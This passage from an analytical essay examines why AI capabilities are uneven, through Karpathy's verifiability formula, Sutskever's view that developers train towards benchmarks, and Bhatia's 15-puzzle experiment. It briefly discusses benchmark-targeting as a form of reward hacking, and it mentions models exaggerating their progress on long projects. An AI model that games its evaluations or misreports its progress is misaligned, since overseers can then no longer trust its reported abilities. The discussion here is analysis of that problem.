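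Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagrees with Lee more deeply. He thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could outmatch people. In Patel's interview, he gives about a one-in-three chance that developers will build superintelligence within a year if nothing slows them down. He expects such a system to be good at learning from real experience. On that view, a model that has practised learning can learn to sell from real customers, without first practising in a perfect imitation of a market.

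How much the gap matters depends on how fast a model closes it. Suppose a model's success rate drops by 30 percentage points when it moves from simulated clients to real ones. If it can halve the loss with every ten real conversations, the loss is below one point after fifty. If halving takes ten thousand conversations, the same model is useless to a small firm. If Patel is right about what today's models lack, they seem closer to the second case when the learning has to last. Their weakness doesn't refute Christiano's forecast, which is about systems that don't exist yet, but it does mean the evidence for Lee's view is stronger for the models people can use now.

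### What developers choose to train

Karpathy himself has added to his account of checkable tasks. In April 2026 he spoke at an event held by Sequoia, an investment firm. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, includes a rough formula:

$$\text{capability spike} \approx \text{verifiability} \times \text{training attention} \times \text{data coverage} \times \text{economic value}$$

An AI system wrote the summary that contains the formula, and he read it before publishing it. In the transcript of the talk, he described it more simply as some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". None of the four factors has a unit. Economic value probably affects ability mainly by attracting attention and data, so also multiplying by economic value counts its effect twice.

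The multiplication is useful for showing that a task needs both an exact check and a developer's interest. With invented numbers, suppose algebra and counting mugs both rate 0.9 for checkability and medical advice rates 0.4, while developers give algebra and medical advice ten units of attention each and mugs one. The products are 9 for algebra, 4 for medical advice and 0.9 for mugs, so the model would do better at medical advice than at counting mugs, even though only the mugs have an exact answer.

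Karpathy's best example is chess, which models got much better at between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He attributes much of the improvement to a large amount of chess data that OpenAI added to pretraining, though some people took it as a sign of general progress. Chess was just as checkable before the change, so checkability can't explain the improvement. His example of a neglected question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away if you want to wash your car. He says even leading models may advise walking because it is so close.

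Developers' attention is a separate explanation from ease of scoring only if something else attracts that attention. A developer can produce thousands of algebra problems with answers by running a short program, whereas a thousand well-graded legal memos require expensive lawyers. If developers concentrate on mathematics because it is easy to score, their attention is just the means by which easy scoring leads to ability. If they concentrate on programming because customers pay for it, attention is a separate cause. Programming is both easy to score and lucrative, so it is an especially poor test of which explanation is right. Valuable work that is hard to score would be a better test, but outsiders don't know how much developers spend on each kind of work.

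Karpathy thinks that almost anything can be made checkable to some extent, for example by having a panel of models judge an essay. He complains that models write bloated code and can't simplify it as far as he would like, and he suspects that training includes no reward for elegance, or only a poor one. But he sees no fundamental obstacle to fixing this. On this view, models are uneven partly because developers haven't yet worked on some skills.

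Sutskever suggested to Patel that developers may take their ideas for training tasks from the benchmarks on which they want to look good. He offered this as one possible explanation for why models do so well on hard tests and yet, when a user points out a bug, fix it by introducing a second bug, then fix the second by bringing back the first. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes the best at it. He expects another student, who practises for 100 hours and also does well, to have the better career.

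This would be a form of reward hacking by the developers, and it can happen even when the grader marks every answer correctly, because the benchmark as a whole can still overstate what the model can do. It would also undermine the evidence for the fourth premise. Benchmarks are easiest to build where answers are exact, so if developers train towards them, measured ability will be highest in exact fields, partly because models are better in those fields and partly because the benchmarks overstate how much better.

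The two explanations can be tested on a new kind of problem in a checkable field. A model should do about as well on it as on the old kinds if exact scoring builds real competence, but much worse if developers have mostly rehearsed the benchmarks. Evidence from mathematics counts against the strong version of Sutskever's suspicion, because models have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, and developers could not have rehearsed them on those proofs. The suspicion remains plausible for ordinary software, where passing tests has been a poor guide to whether maintainers would accept the code.

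*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argues that if developers were close to a system that learns as people do, training on checkable results in this way would be pointless, because the system could pick up the skills at work. One weakness in this argument is that a company might reasonably pay to teach a skill once, before release, even if every copy of its model could learn it later. But it would have less reason to do so for skills that few customers need, and gaps in those skills will last longest.

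### Gaps left by imitation

A small experiment by Aatish Bhatia shows how a model can end up uneven when the score is exact and nobody neglects the task. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model from scratch to solve the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The experiment had four steps:

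1. He invented a language with 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop for a finished puzzle.
2. A conventional program, the teacher, solved a million randomly scrambled boards. Each solution became one sentence, made up of the 16 squares of the starting board followed by the number of the tile that moves at each step.
3. The model learned to predict the next token in these sentences, as in ordinary pretraining.
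4. He gave it 3,000 new boards and let it complete the sentences.

The model made exactly the same moves as the teacher on 2,996 of the 3,000 boards. Of the other four, it solved two by a different route and failed to solve two. It can't have memorised the solutions, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion solvable arrangements and the model had seen a million.

Bhatia then gave it a board that was one move from finished. The model made a few wrong moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already in order, where it only had to write the full stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 per cent.

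The reason is that easy boards are extremely rare among random ones. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a set of a million random boards has a roughly 72 per cent chance of containing none at all. Training lowers the average loss

$$L=\sum_b q(b)\,\ell(b)$$

where $q(b)$ is how often board $b$ occurs as a starting position and $\ell(b)$ is the model's loss on it. Even if the loss on the easy boards were a thousand times as high as on the others, they would add only about 0.03 per cent to the average. The training program has almost no reason to care about them.

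The failure is odd because every solution passes through a board one move from finished. The model makes the right last move nearly every time when it reaches that board through a long solution, but it fails when it starts from the same board. It had learned to continue the teacher's solutions, and none of them started there. Bhatia notes that human learners show the opposite pattern, since a six-year-old can finish the easy board long before learning to solve a scrambled one.

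All of this can happen with an accurate grader. The score compared each predicted move with the teacher's, and the teacher's moves solved the puzzle. Uneven coverage is therefore a plausible alternative to the scoring explanation for mistakes on easy, checkable questions, such as miscounting mugs. It doesn't explain why a model would exaggerate its progress on a long project.

Reinforcement learning with an exact check wouldn't necessarily help. If the model practised on random boards, it would almost never attempt easy ones, so the check could rarely correct its mistakes on them. Adding easy boards to the teacher's examples would probably help, without any change to the score.

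A commercial language model is trained on text of every kind, including puzzles for beginners, so it won't have this gap. But writers leave out a lot that every reader already knows. Hardly anyone has had reason to explain that a car must be at the car wash to get washed, which may be why a model that can restructure a large program gets the question wrong.
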